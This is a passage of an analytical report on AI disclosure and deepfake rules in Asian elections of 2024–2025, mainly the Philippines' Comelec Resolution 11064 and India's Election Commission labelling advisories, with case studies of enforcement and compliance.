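# Did AI disclosure rules work in Asia's 2024 and 2025 elections?

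## What a disclosure rule for AI campaign content is and how it could work

A disclosure rule for AI campaign content lets candidates and parties use images, audio or video made with AI if they label the material. Many Asian countries held elections between January 2024 and November 2025, as tools for faking a face or voice became cheap, and their governments and election bodies responded differently. The Philippines asked campaigns to label AI content, as did India from 2025. South Korea combined a labelling duty with a ban in the last 90 days before a vote. Singapore and Taiwan targeted deceptive fakes of candidates, whether or not they were labelled. Other countries held elections without any law written for AI.

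### Synthetic media, deepfakes and shallowfakes

Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI, whether or not it fools anyone. In May 2024, during India's general election, an AI-made video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi dancing spread online, and Modi called it a "delight" (Waghre 2026, *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*).

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, recording or video of a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. In August 2023 several Taiwanese newsrooms received by email a recording in which a voice like that of Ko Wen-je, a presidential candidate, criticised Vice President Lai Ching-te's trip to the United States and claimed that Lai's team had paid people to take part. The recording was fabricated, and it is one of three cases in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing*.

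A shallowfake, or cheapfake, is false or misleading media made without AI, by cutting, recaptioning or simple editing. Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) gives the example of a candidate who said "I do not support tax increases" and an advertisement that plays the voice saying "I support tax increases". An editor could do this by cutting the words "do not". A voice-cloning tool could produce the same false sentence, and voters who heard it would be equally misled.

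A rule that applies only to AI therefore misses half of that example. Singapore's lawmakers avoided this gap with a ban that also covers dubbing, splicing and Photoshop, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024). People can also mistake real footage for AI. In November 2023, Modi warned about deepfakes after seeing a video that appeared to show him performing a Garba, a traditional dance, but the footage was real and the dancer was a lookalike.

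Waghre also sorts political fakes by whether they are realistic and whether they flatter or attack. These distinctions help show which fakes a rule covers. A duty to label all AI campaign material covers both a cartoonish tribute to a party leader and a realistic forged confession, while a ban on realistic fakes covers only the confession.

### Labels, bans and the force behind them

Under a disclosure rule, unlike a prohibition, labelling a clip generally makes it lawful. Labelled clips are generally lawful in the Philippines, as long as nobody uses them to spread falsehoods. In South Korea, a label does not make a clip lawful in the last 90 days before an election. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) objects that campaigners break the law even if they mark the material as a deepfake and the person shown has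 agreed to it. Singapore's law exempts private messages and authorised news agencies but not labelled fakes, though a defendant might still argue that the label was so large that no reasonable viewer would have believed the clip.

The argument for a ban is largely practical. Older laws in the region mostly required prosecutors to show that a falsehood was likely to do harm, which is hard. In *Every Fake You Make* (Verfassungsblog, October 2024), the legal scholar Lasse Schuldt noted that Singapore's general law against online falsehoods, in force since 2019, had produced no criminal convictions. But his article is mainly a warning that once prosecutors no longer have to show probable harm, harmless fakes become crimes too and people grow more careful about speaking. A disclosure rule avoids most of this problem, but it relies on the cooperation of the person making the fake, and someone who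 wants to deceive has no reason to cooperate.

News reports tend to call all of these "AI rules", which hides large differences in legal force.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, with penalties that courts apply. Under South Korea's statute, breaking the 90-day ban can bring up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won (about €6,800 to €34,000). Omitting the label outside the 90 days brings a fine of up to 10 million won. Taiwan's presidential election act (Taipei City Government, *總統副總統選舉罷免法*, 2023) sets a maximum of five years in prison for spreading harmful falsehoods to sway a vote, and seven if the offender uses a deepfake of a candidate.

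An election-body resolution is a rule that the authority running the vote makes under its existing powers. The Philippine Commission on Elections (Comelec) issued Resolution 11064, *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024), in September 2024. It binds campaigns, but the commissioners tied its bans to an existing offence in the Omnibus Election Code, which covers false and alarming reports about matters such as ballot printing, postponed polls and the general conduct of an election. It is unclear how far that offence covers a fake that merely insults a candidate.

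An advisory is a written instruction whose force depends on other law. The Election Commission of India (ECI) sent one to parties on 6 May 2024, announced in its *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024). It reminded parties of existing law, told them not to publish deepfakes and gave them three hours to remove any that came to their notice, but it did not require them to label AI content. A second advisory, in January 2025, added that duty, and a third, in October 2025, fixed the label's size at a tenth of the visible area. The commission invoked its constitutional power over elections, but the duties described in Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) carry no fine or prison term.

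### Which elections took place under which rule

| Polling date | Election | Rule on AI campaign content | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2024 | Bangladesh, parliament | No law specific to AI | – |
| 13 January 2024 | Taiwan, president and legislature | Prohibition of harmful deepfakes of candidates; removal on a candidate's request | Statute |
| 8 February 2024 | Pakistan, parliament | No law specific to AI | – |
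| 14 February 2024 | Indonesia, president and legislature | No law specific to AI | – |
| 10 April 2024 | South Korea, parliament | Prohibition for 90 days; label duty before that | Statute |
| 19 April to 1 June 2024 | India, parliament | From 6 May: parties to remove deepfakes; no label duty | Advisory |
| 21 September 2024 | Sri Lanka, president | No law specific to AI | – |
| 27 October 2024 | Japan, lower house | No law specific to AI | – |
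| 14 November 2024 | Sri Lanka, parliament | No law specific to AI | – |
| 3 May 2025 | Singapore, parliament | Prohibition of realistic fakes of candidates | Statute |
| 12 May 2025 | Philippines, midterm | Disclosure rule, plus bans on fakes that spread falsehoods | Election-body resolution |
| 3 June 2025 | South Korea, president | Prohibition for 90 days; label duty before that | Statute |
| 20 July 2025 | Japan, upper house | No law specific to AI | – |
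| 6 and 11 November 2025 | Bihar, India (state election, not national) | Disclosure rule | Advisory |

The table provides much less evidence about labelling than its length suggests, because only one national election in it, the Philippine midterm, had a labelling requirement in force through polling day.

South Korea had a label duty on paper, but its 2024 and 2025 elections were both tests of a ban on realistic deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. The Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th* reported that the ban took effect on 29 January 2024. That was 72 days before the April vote, so from then on a label could not make a realistic fake lawful. The 2025 presidential election was a snap vote, held 60 days after the Constitutional Court removed the president from office, so the formal contest again fell entirely within the 90 days.

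India issued its first advisory after two of the seven polling days had passed, and the advisory did not require labels. Bihar, a state of well over 100 million people, is the Indian case relevant to labelling. The Tribune's *No AI tricks this election, EC warns Bihar parties ahead of polls* gives the state's two polling days. The October advisory, which specified the exact label size, came 13 days before the first of them.

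### From the rule to the voter

For a label to protect a vote, six things have to go right.

1. The rule covers the maker. The Philippine label duty applies to the material of candidates and parties, and India's applies to parties, candidates and campaign representatives. A supporter with a large following may fall outside both. So may a paid disinformation operator, meaning a person or firm that takes money to spread political falsehood or fake support through accounts that hide the client. Comelec at first required private people who ran campaign pages to register them, then dropped that requirement in November 2024, as The Manila Times' *Comelec amends guidelines on use of social media* (2024) reported.
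2. The maker adds the label. For a party posting an AI-made greeting this costs little. For the maker of a forged confession it defeats the purpose.
3. Somebody finds the unlabelled fakes in time. Many travel through closed chat groups, a problem that Korean officials were still describing in 2026, in Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes*. Even with the file in hand, proof can be out of reach. Taiwanese police, with programs priced at NT$20 million, could say only that one suspect video was 60 percent likely to be a deepfake, according to a Taipei Times editorial on the site of the Taiwan Tati Cultural and Educational Foundation.
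4. Platforms remove the fakes, or the authorities punish the makers. An election body often starts with a deletion request, which asks a platform to take a post down. Such a request is neither a finding of guilt nor proof that the post disappeared. Punishment tends to come late: the Korean election commission filed its first complaint under the ban on 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential vote, as The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* reported.
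5. Voters see the label. Anyone who crops a video, or films a screen with a phone, can lose it.
6. The label changes what voters believe. A person can read "AI-generated" and still come away thinking worse of the candidate.

The losses at each step multiply. In a purely hypothetical case, deceptive AI clips get 800 views and each step works half the time. The rule covers the makers of clips that account for 400 of those views, and those makers label clips that account for 200. Viewers notice the label in 100 views, or 12.5 percent of the total. The label changes the viewer's mind in half of those, so the rule protects viewers in 50 of the 800 views.

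Enforcement adds something back. Of the 200 views that should have come with a label and did not, suppose the authorities find the clip in time for 100, and platforms remove it in time for 50. The rule has now protected 100 views. In symbols, the protected share is

c × [ l × n × b + (1 − l) × f × r ]

where c is the share that the rule covers, l the share of covered content with a label, n the share of labels that viewers notice, and b the share of noticed labels that change a belief. For content without a label, f is the share that the authorities find in time and r the share of those finds that platforms remove in time. With every value at one half, the result is 12.5 percent.

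Under this formula, better compliance doesn't necessarily protect more voters. If l is 1, so that every covered maker complies, the protected share is still 12.5 percent, because all 400 covered views carry labels, viewers notice 200 of them, and 100 change their minds. Better compliance helps only if labels do more for voters than removal would have done. Increasing coverage always helps, and raising c from one half to one doubles the protected share to 25 percent.

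In practice, the steps are not independent, which probably makes matters worse. Suppose a campaign season produces 100 AI clips covered by the rule, 80 harmless and 20 deceptive, and the makers of the harmless clips label all of them while the deceivers label none. Compliance, the share of covered content that carries the required label, is 80 percent, but the labels have protected nobody from a deceptive clip.

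### How anyone could tell whether a rule worked

A compliance audit measures the second step. Researchers sample campaign posts, decide which ones the rule covers and count the labels. As the 80 percent example shows, an audit can find high compliance even when the rule fails. Low compliance is more informative. Waghre discusses official posts from India's ruling party and finds that few, if any, followed the labelling guidelines. This is one writer's reading of selected posts rather than a sampled audit, but the posts came from the people the rule addressed.

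Experiments can test the last two steps. Researchers show the same clip to two randomly chosen groups, with the label for only one of them, and compare what people believe afterwards. These experiments don't show whether campaigns will use labels.

Counts of fakes before and after a rule are easier to find but much harder to interpret, because the technology changes in between. In India's 2024 general election, when parties had no duty to label synthetic media, fact-checkers found that it made up only a small share of the false claims they debunked. The labelling advisories came in 2025, as the tools were improving rapidly. Someone who simply compared the two years might wrongly conclude that labelling increased the number of deepfakes.

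In principle, researchers can estimate a rule's effect by comparing countries with and without one. Suppose fact-checkers find 50 deepfakes at one election and 100 at the next, after a labelling rule has come in. If the number in a similar country without a rule rose from 50 to 200 over the same years, the rule may have halved the number there would otherwise have been. Similar countries are hard to find, though, because governments that expect trouble are more likely to legislate, and a country with more fact-checkers will find more fakes.

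Official claims of success usually lack a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that works on elections, profiled Comelec in Arizona State University's *Country Profile*. The profile credits online monitoring around the 2025 vote with "significantly reducing the spread of harmful narratives". It draws mainly on interviews with the election body's own experts and gives no figure for what would have spread without the monitoring, so it can't show whether the claim is true.

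A low number of deepfakes is weak evidence that a disclosure rule worked. The rule may have deterred people, but makers may instead have lacked the skill or money. Waghre attributes India's low count in 2024 to technical limits and sees no sign of restraint. People may also have used shallowfakes because they were cheaper, or shared deepfakes in private chats where nobody counted them.

A low count of deepfakes also doesn't show that they, or the rules against them, did not matter, because it gives every clip the same weight. On the eve of the final polling day in the Indian state of Maharashtra in November 2024, the ruling party's official account posted what it called leaked audio implicating its opponents in a scam. Fact-checkers judged that at least three of the clips appeared to be AI-generated. Those three clips would add only three to a count of fakes, however many voters heard them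 overnight.

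## Mandatory disclosure in the Philippines

Before Comelec settled on labels, its chairman, George Garcia, proposed in 2024 banning AI and deepfakes from the campaign for the May 2025 midterm election and wanted candidates who used them charged and disqualified, according to PTV News' *Comelec wants raps, DQ vs. poll bets who use AI, deepfake*. Election lawyers advised a lighter approach. In July 2024 they urged Comelec to regulate the use of AI but not the content of campaign messages, Vera Files' *Comelec urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content* reported.

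The commissioners adopted Resolution 11064 on 17 September 2024, and it was closer to the lawyers' advice. When Senator Francis Tolentino asked about it, Garcia said Comelec would not "absolutely" prohibit AI, because it could be helpful in the right hands, according to *No absolute ban of AI from poll campaign*.

### What campaigns had to register and label

Enforcement was to start from a register of campaign accounts. Under the September text, candidates, parties and their campaign teams had until 13 December 2024 to register their official pages, websites, podcasts and blogs, as did any private person who ran a page mainly to promote or defeat a candidate. Each applicant sent Comelec a form, a copy of an identity card and a notarised promise not to use social media or AI for disinformation and not to take foreign money to influence the vote. Comelec would publish the approved accounts,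 so an official who found an unlabelled video on a listed page would know who was responsible for it.

The labelling duty is narrower, covering the campaign materials "of candidates and political parties" that use AI, although another sentence requires "any entity involved in distributing" synthetic election media to make sure the disclaimers are there. Comelec defined AI broadly, as computer systems that simulate human intelligence, and made no exception for minor edits. Read literally, the duty applies even if a designer only used an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a poster.

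A valid disclaimer must state that the content was manipulated with AI, describe the changes in detail, and confirm that everyone depicted consented beforehand. It must be part of the material itself, not a separate file.

| Medium | Form of the disclaimer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Posters and other images | Text at least as large as the largest lettering in the material, in a contrasting colour and boxed or otherwise set apart | On the image |
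| Video and animation | Written text and a spoken statement | At the beginning and the end |
| Audio | A spoken statement that an average listener can easily hear | At the beginning and the end |

These terms are demanding. Suppose a poster reads "VOTE FOR SANTOS" above a crowd enlarged with AI. A minimal disclaimer might be "Manipulated using artificial intelligence. Crowd generated by AI. All people shown gave consent." The disclaimer has 96 characters to the slogan's 15, and its lettering must be at least as large, so it takes up more than six times as much space as the slogan.

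Short videos have a similar problem. At about 150 words a minute, a speaker needs some five seconds to say that 13-word disclaimer. A campaign that includes it at both ends of a 15-second clip has less than five seconds left for its message. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Philippines 2025 Final Report* (2025), by an observer team that the Philippine authorities had invited, gives the share of videos under a minute among contestants' Facebook video posts as 22.6 percent. Even an honest campaign therefore has a reason to shorten the disclaimer.

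The consent statement probably matters more than the lettering. A campaign that makes an AI video mocking an opponent can't truthfully declare that the opponent agreed to it, and a party can't get consent from a dead president it recreates to endorse its candidates. Such videos breach the guidelines however large their labels are, so the Philippine disclosure rule works much like a ban on campaigns' attack videos.

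Campaigns must also use watermarks, encrypted metadata or similar technology to record when they created the material and how they edited it. Comelec didn't specify a technical standard, and *COMELEC Social Media Rules*, a guide by the law firm NDV Law, advises campaigns to consult technology experts. Platforms are supposed to show viewers a notice once Comelec tells them that someone has manipulated a post with AI.

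### Which fakes are banned and what the penalties are

Article V of the resolution bans some fakes whether or not they are labeled. It applies to "any individual", candidate or not, and prohibits using deepfakes, cheapfakes or "softfakes" (subtly edited photos or videos) to spread falsehoods for or against a candidate, or about the election system. It also bans using bots, fake accounts and coordinated posting for the same purposes.

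AI content without the required disclaimer is also on the list, but everything on the list is covered only "if committed for purposes of propagating disinformation and misinformation". If a candidate releases an AI-made jingle with no disclaimer and no falsehood in it, Comelec can make the candidate explain why it should not file a complaint, and can ask platforms to remove the jingle. If a rival's unlabelled clip falsely announces that a polling place has moved, the missing disclaimer may also be part of a crime.

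Article V invokes section 261(z)(11) of the Omnibus Election Code, the 1985 statute that still governs Philippine elections. Prosecutors must show that a person spread false and alarming reports, or false orders or messages, to disrupt the election or confuse voters. The commissioners' definition of misinformation includes falsehoods spread with no intent to mislead, but a court would presumably still ask about purpose, so Article V is wider than the offence. The false polling-place clip fits the offence easily because the code specifically mentions transfers of polling places. It is doubtful that a fake that only insults a candidate would qualify.

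Resolution 11064 contains no penalty of its own. Section 264 of the code, reproduced in Supra's *Section 264. Penalties*, punishes any election offence with one to six years in prison without probation and the loss of the right to vote and to hold public office. If a court convicts a party's officials, the party must pay a fine of at least 10,000 pesos, about €160. These penalties are severe for an individual campaign manager, but the minimum party fine would be negligible in a national campaign.

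Comelec can pursue an election offence on probable cause, but regional trial courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The EU Election Observation Mission criticised this difference because people can face prosecution on thin evidence. A case over an AI fake may be strong enough to open but too weak to win if nobody can prove who made the file and why.

### Resolution 11064-A and private supporters

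The requirement to register private pages lasted less than two months. On 30 October 2024, current and former lawmakers of the Makabayan bloc, a progressive alliance, wrote to Comelec that the resolution was "overbroad". Chi (2024), in *Comelec drops social media registration rule for candidates' supporters*, reported that the letter described social media users' worries about losing posts and accounts under a loose definition of disinformation.

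Comelec backed down on 13 November with Resolution 11064-A, which limits registration to the official accounts of candidates and parties. Campaign teams no longer have to register their accounts either. Patinio's *Comelec registration not required for private online accounts* reports that the commissioners justified the change by citing private individuals' right to free expression.

The amendment did not change the disclaimer requirements or the list of banned acts, according to NDV Law. A private supporter who makes a deepfake to spread a falsehood can still break Article V. But the amendment deprived officials of a list of who ran each supporters' page, which makes an unlabelled fake harder to trace.

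It is less clear whether Comelec could still ask platforms to remove private supporters' posts. Chi reported that it could no longer do so when supporters broke campaign rules, only when official channels did. But NDV Law still lists removal requests among the steps that follow any banned act. Both can be right if Comelec gave up removal requests for breaches such as failing to register but kept them for the falsehoods in Article V. In that case, Comelec could not ask platforms to remove a supporter's AI video that lacked a label but contained no falsehood.

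### The Ang Probinsyano video

Ang Probinsyano was one of 155 party-list groups competing for 63 House seats in a separate nationwide vote in 2025. On 27 March, six weeks into the campaign, a Facebook page called Pinoy Time Traveler posted an advertisement for the group. Boy Abunda, a veteran television host, voiced it. One clip showed a man in what appeared to be an Ang Probinsyano shirt, and another showed a construction worker wearing a cap with the group's ballot number.

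FactRakers, a fact-checking project run by journalism students at the University of the Philippines, asked the page's administrator about the video. The administrator confirmed that it was AI-made and that none of the people in it were real. Three detection tools also classified it as AI-made with high confidence. The fact-checking coalition Tsek.ph published the findings on its site under the rating "needs context".

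Facebook showed an AI label on the post, so a viewer could learn that the workers were not real. But the advertisement did not meet the resolution's requirement for a written and a spoken notice at the beginning and end of the video. Two other AI videos by the same page, which Ang Probinsyano reposted on its own Facebook page in March and April, had written disclaimers but no spoken ones.

A practical reason to put the notice inside the video is that Facebook's label is attached to the post, so it is lost when someone downloads the file and uploads it elsewhere. The advertisement had over 2,800 views on Facebook, 7,900 on Instagram and 4,500 on TikTok, so about four in five views came from outside Facebook. Tsek.ph reported a label only on the Facebook copy.

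If the party commissioned this advertisement from Pinoy Time Traveler, it was party material and needed the full disclaimer. If an admirer made it unprompted, the duty to disclose would rest on the rule's vaguer sentence about distributors. The two reposted videos are a clearer case, because the party itself distributed AI content without the spoken notice. The campaign seems willing to disclose but complied with only part of a burdensome rule. Voters probably lost little, since the advertisement did not attribute invented words to a real opponent.

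### The Quiboloy avatar

On 19 April 2025, a Facebook page named Dyan Hrtlz posted a video of a foreign-looking man endorsing Apollo Quiboloy, a detained religious leader who was running for the Senate with PDP-Laban, former president Rodrigo Duterte's party. The man was a fictitious avatar that the page's owner had animated with Pippit, a tool that lip-syncs ready-made avatars to a typed script.

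The fact-checkers identified the avatar as one that Pippit calls "Mat outdoors". A reverse image search found it in several other AI videos, some with clear AI labels. The Quiboloy video had none, and it contained errors about Quiboloy's church and the Roman Catholic Church. By the time Tsek.ph reported on the post, it had 1,300 reactions, 100 comments and 1,900 shares, which could have carried the video beyond the page's 6,400 followers.

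An invented foreigner's praise may sway voters because it looks like independent support. A disclosure notice would have removed most of that appeal, but the rule was hard to apply to this video. The page dated from 26 November 2024, eight days after Comelec publicised the exemption for private supporters, and did not have to register. The fact-check does not connect the page to Quiboloy or PDP-Laban, so its posts may not have counted as a candidate's materials. Under Article V, officials would have had to show that the owner meant to spread electoral falsehoods, and to convict, a court would have had to treat a fictitious endorsement as a false report about the conduct of the election.

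In both cases students found the problem. There is no public record that Comelec acted on either video.

### What Task Force KKK did

Comelec's enforcement arm is Task Force KKK sa Halalan. KKK stands for the Filipino words for truth, honesty and justice. The commission set up the task force in July 2023 as Task Force Kontra Fake News and later renamed it. Comelec's education and information department and its law department lead it. Under the resolution, its staff preserve evidence of a suspected violation, check the report and issue a show-cause order, which requires the recipient to explain in writing why a complaint should not follow. They can file a complaint without waiting for the public to do so. They can also send a platform a removal request that gives the post's exact address and the provision it breaches.

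Meta, Google and TikTok signed a pledge of support in October 2024, according to ABS-CBN's *Social media platforms vow to support Comelec fight vs disinformation* (2024). The task force needed their goodwill because, as Garcia complained, the country has no law regulating social media and Comelec must plead with private companies to take content down, according to DZRH's *Comelec Chairman Garcia laments lack of social media regulation in the PH*.

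Comelec sent Meta 1,326 removal requests during the campaign, and Meta approved 94 percent of them within 24 hours, according to the EU Election Observation Mission. Meta refused or took longer to answer the other requests, about 80 in all. Shortly before polling day, Renato Paraiso, an official of the Philippine technology department, praised Meta's efforts but complained of delays in removals, as *Meta takes down 'thousands' of fake accounts, pages as May 12* reported.

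The 1,326 requests covered harmful content in general, and the EU mission gave no breakdown, so the share that concerned AI is unknown. TikTok removed 4,100 posts between 7 and 12 May for violating its own policies, but that figure does not separate out AI content either. According to DZRH, Representative Antonino Roman asked Garcia for a report on what had been taken down, and Garcia replied that one was being prepared. The report could show how many requests concerned AI, and how many of those concerned a missing label.

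The 94 percent measures only how Meta responded to posts that officials had already found, not how much harmful content Comelec dealt with. If the task force had sent only ten requests and Meta had approved all ten, the rate would have been 100 percent.

The search for the posts became more organised very late. The task force formally opened its Threat Monitoring Center on 9 May 2025, three days before the vote, according to ABS-CBN's *Halalan Threat Monitoring Center to fight 'fake news'* (2025). The campaign for national seats had begun on 11 February. PTV News' *24/7 threat monitoring center launched vs. online disinformation* reported that the centre's software could detect AI content within minutes. That claim is optimistic compared with the 60 percent certainty that Taiwanese police obtained for one video. Around polling day, Comelec and two other government bodies also used a commercial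 service that tracks viral posts, according to International IDEA's profile at Arizona State University.

GMA News' *Castro asks Comelec, DICT to take down deepfake videos linking her* reported that a candidate also asked for removals. In a letter dated 11 March 2025, France Castro, a House member and one of Makabayan's leading figures, asked Comelec and the technology department to take down AI videos that falsely linked her and allied candidates to communist rebels. Filipinos call this practice red-tagging, and it can put its targets in physical danger. The labelling duty did not help Castro. The useful part of the resolution was fast removal, which would have been equally useful against a video made without AI.

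In April 2025, Comelec issued show-cause orders under Resolution 11064 to four candidates in Masbate province over a message that had gone out through an emergency alert system. The message began "Emergency Alert: Extreme" and listed the candidates' names and the offices they sought. Comelec treated it as fake news under Article V and gave the candidates five days to answer, according to Argosino (2025), *Masbate bets issued show cause orders over alert system use*. The orders did not concern AI or labels.

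No show-cause order, complaint or conviction for omitting an AI disclaimer in the 2025 election has become public. Comelec was willing to use its powers against candidates during the campaign, as the EU mission described orders over vote buying and sexist remarks, and one candidate's disqualification for such remarks. Some unlabelled AI posts may have been among the 1,326 removal requests, and a private warning would leave no public record. Still, campaign managers deciding in 2028 whether to include the spoken notice will have no known case of anyone being penalised for omitting it.

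### The censorship concern

In 11064-A, Comelec addressed only part of the objection in Makabayan's letter. It dropped registration, the easiest burden to give up, but kept the broad definition of disinformation. It also kept its power to decide that a post meets that definition and to ask for the post's removal before any court has looked at it.

Garcia replied that Comelec regulates campaigning without censoring it. "We won't interfere with the contents of their online campaigns," he said in a radio interview, adding that doing so might violate free speech, according to Inquirer Plus' *Comelec justifies regulation of poll materials online*. This is a fair account of the labelling duty, since a campaign may make whatever AI advertisement it likes if it discloses the use of AI and has the consent of the people shown.

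The reply works less well for Article V. Officials can't tell whether a post is misinformation without judging its content, and they have to judge it quickly for removal to do any good. The definition includes innocent mistakes, so a supporter who shares an inaccurate clip in good faith could have the post removed, even if no prosecutor would take the case. Meta is not obliged to act on a removal request, but its approval rate suggests that it usually did.

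The EU Election Observation Mission's concerns about Comelec's lawmaking were mostly about rules other than those on AI. It objected to Resolutions 11116 and 11127, which made discriminatory and sexist conduct an election offence, arguing that Comelec cannot expand criminal liability without Congress. On digital campaigning and AI, the mission noted that Comelec had made substantial changes by resolution while the statutes stayed the same, and that most of the people it consulted welcomed the changes. It added that some resolutions had in effect created new law and were open to legal challenge, and gave online voting from abroad as an example.

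### AI rules in the 2026 votes

Resolution 11064 was written only for the 2025 national and local elections and the parliamentary election in Bangsamoro, the autonomous Muslim region in the south. The Bangsamoro vote was postponed from May to October 2025, and in June 2026 Comelec was still preparing for it, along with a special election in Cavite province, according to Daily Tribune's *Comelec gears up for BARMM, Cavite special polls, BSKE* (2026). The resolution specifies the year 2025 for the national and local elections but not for the Bangsamoro vote, so it arguably still applied there. It is unclear whether Comelec enforced the resolution's AI provisions in either contest.

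More is known about the village and youth council elections planned for November 2026. That June, Comelec warned the public about posts claiming that the vote had been postponed, and Task Force KKK stepped up its monitoring of social media. Daily Tribune's *Comelec warns vs fake posts claiming barangay polls are postponed* (2026) reported that the commission cited the prison terms in section 264. The article mentioned no AI rule. Comelec had little need for one, since the 1985 code makes a false report about "the postponement of the election" an offence regardless of the tool used to make it. In October, Comelec was still denying false claims about the vote, including a fake December schedule, according to Daily Tribune's *BSKE elections*.

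By then Comelec had turned much of its attention to its own staff's use of AI. Nearly half of the more than 1,000 respondents to a 2025 survey said they used AI in their daily work, and in 2026 the commission began planning rules for buying and supervising AI tools, according to Arizona State University's profile. The pressure for a statute on AI fakes has come from law enforcement. The National Bureau of Investigation has urged Congress to pass a law against disinformation and AI-generated content, and the police say existing cybercrime and libel laws are often not enough against large, coordinated operations that use AI, according to *Deepfakes, online harassment are public order concerns*.

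## Labelling by advisory in India

Comelec could threaten Philippine campaigns with prosecution under an election statute. India's election commission, the ECI, had no such threat behind its three advisories.

### From removal to labels

The Election Commission of India (ECI) issued the first advisory on 6 May 2024, during the general election. The advisory set a three-hour limit for removing deepfakes and required parties to warn the member responsible, report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platforms, and take persistent problems to a government appeals committee.

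Removal took much longer in a case from the same week. On 4 May the Karnataka branch of Prime Minister Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted a cartoon showing two leaders of Congress, the main opposition party, putting eggs in a nest. JURIST's *India ruling party deletes X post targeting Muslims after Election Commission order* (2024) reported that the post disappeared from X on 8 May, after an order from the ECI. Karnataka had finished voting the day before. The cartoon was not a deepfake, and the objection was to its treatment of Muslims, but it was on a party's official account, where removal should have been easiest.

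The ECI introduced labels in its second advisory, on 16 January 2025. It told parties to mark material that AI had "generated or significantly altered" and to put disclaimers in advertisements that used synthetic content, according to The Pioneer's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* (2025). The ECI suggested wordings but set no size for the label, so a party could comply with tiny lettering. In early October, before Bihar's state election, it reminded parties there to label such content and said it was keeping a strict watch on social media, The Tribune reported. About two weeks later it replaced the general request with specific measurements for the labels.

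### The October 2025 label

*Contaminating level-playing field* (Joy, 2025) describes the third advisory, which took effect on its release on 24 October. The advisory requires campaigns to put a clear and legible label, "such as" *AI-Generated*, *Digitally Enhanced* or *Synthetic Content*, on any image, audio or video they make or alter with AI. It no longer includes the word "significantly", so even slight AI edits now seem to need a label.

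| Medium | Minimum label | Position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 10% of the visible area | Not specified | 1080 × 1080 pixels: a strip 108 pixels high |
| Video | 10% of the visible area | Top of the screen | 1080 × 1920 pixels: a strip 192 pixels high |
| Audio | First 10% of the running time | Start | 60 seconds: 6 seconds |

On a vertical phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, a label that covers a tenth of the picture and spans its full width is 192 pixels high. On a phone with a screen 15 centimetres tall, that is a strip of 1.5 centimetres. A label half as wide would have to be 384 pixels high.

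India's labelling rule is less burdensome than the Philippine disclaimer, which could take up two thirds of a 15-second clip. The Indian strip covers part of the screen without taking up any time, and a 15-second audio clip needs only a 1.5-second notice. But if the notice has to fill the first tenth of a recording, a ten-minute speech in a cloned voice would need a full minute of it. A campaign could interpret the clause more loosely and say "AI-generated" once during that minute.

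A party that forges a rival's speech can label it "Digitally Enhanced", which many viewers would take to mean that somebody had sharpened the picture. Because the strip sits at the top edge, anyone can also crop it off and keep 90 percent of the picture.

Campaigns must also name whoever made the content, but they can do so in the caption or in the file's metadata, which most viewers never open. Parties must keep internal records of all their AI campaign material, with the creator's details and timestamps, for the ECI to check on request, according to NDTV's *Poll Body Directs Parties To Declare AI-Generated, Synthetic Content*. If a misleading AI clip appears on an official party account, the party must remove it within three hours of someone noticing or reporting it.

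The ECI also banned parties from publishing or forwarding material that "is unlawful and misrepresents" a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent, in a way likely to mislead voters. The ban applies only when all these conditions are met, and it is rather circular because the material must already be unlawful. India has no equivalent of the Philippine consent requirement, so an Indian campaign can probably release an AI video mocking a rival if the label is clear enough that nobody takes the video for real.

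### What happens to a party that ignores the advisory

The ECI based the October advisory on Article 324 of the constitution, which gives it the superintendence, direction and control of elections. This power allows it to instruct parties during a campaign but not to create a crime. The ECI also reminded parties of the Information Technology Rules of 2021, but those rules mainly bind platforms and affect a party when a platform takes down its post.

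Removal is therefore the most direct consequence of a breach, and the ECI told campaigns to expect it, according to The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*. In Bihar, election officers in all 243 constituencies had instructions to check for labels and treat an unlabelled AI post as a breach of the Model Code of Conduct, Patna Press reported. The code is a set of campaign guidelines that applies once the ECI announces an election. It is not a statute either, but the ECI can reprimand a party or bar a politician from campaigning for a few days, as it did to several politicians in the 2019 general election.

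A party that posts an unlabelled AI video of a bridge it really built risks a removal order and perhaps a reprimand. Any more severe penalty depends on another law, and so on what the video shows. If it shows a rival confessing to bribery, police can open a case for forgery or impersonation, and a false statement about a candidate's character can be a "corrupt practice" under the Representation of the People Act of 1951. These laws apply with or without an advisory, and labelling the video would not necessarily prevent a case.

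Timing is also a problem. Rizwan and Srivastava (2025) wrote in *Loudspeakers To Language Models* that the ECI's instructions "carry no real weight" outside the period of the code. The ECI declared the October advisory in force at all general elections and by-elections until further orders, but a party can still release AI videos for months before the code begins. Officials also don't see most of these videos in advance. *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (CEO Delhi, 2024), a set of training slides from the capital's chief electoral officer, explains that posts on a party's own social media accounts do not count as political advertisements, so they don't need the approval that advertisements need before they run.

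### Compliance and police cases in Bihar

Parties in Bihar had been making AI videos for months before the October advisory. Janata Dal (United), the party of the state's chief minister, made a series in which the comic-book hero Chacha Chaudhary admires new roads and flyovers. Rizwan and Srivastava found that one of these clips had over 400,000 views and no AI notice, though few viewers could have mistaken it for real footage. They also interviewed a consultant whose firm made more troubling videos, which showed Modi speaking to voters in local dialects. The firm sent these directly to people on WhatsApp. The consultant admitted that they had no watermark and that voters often couldn't tell them from real speeches.

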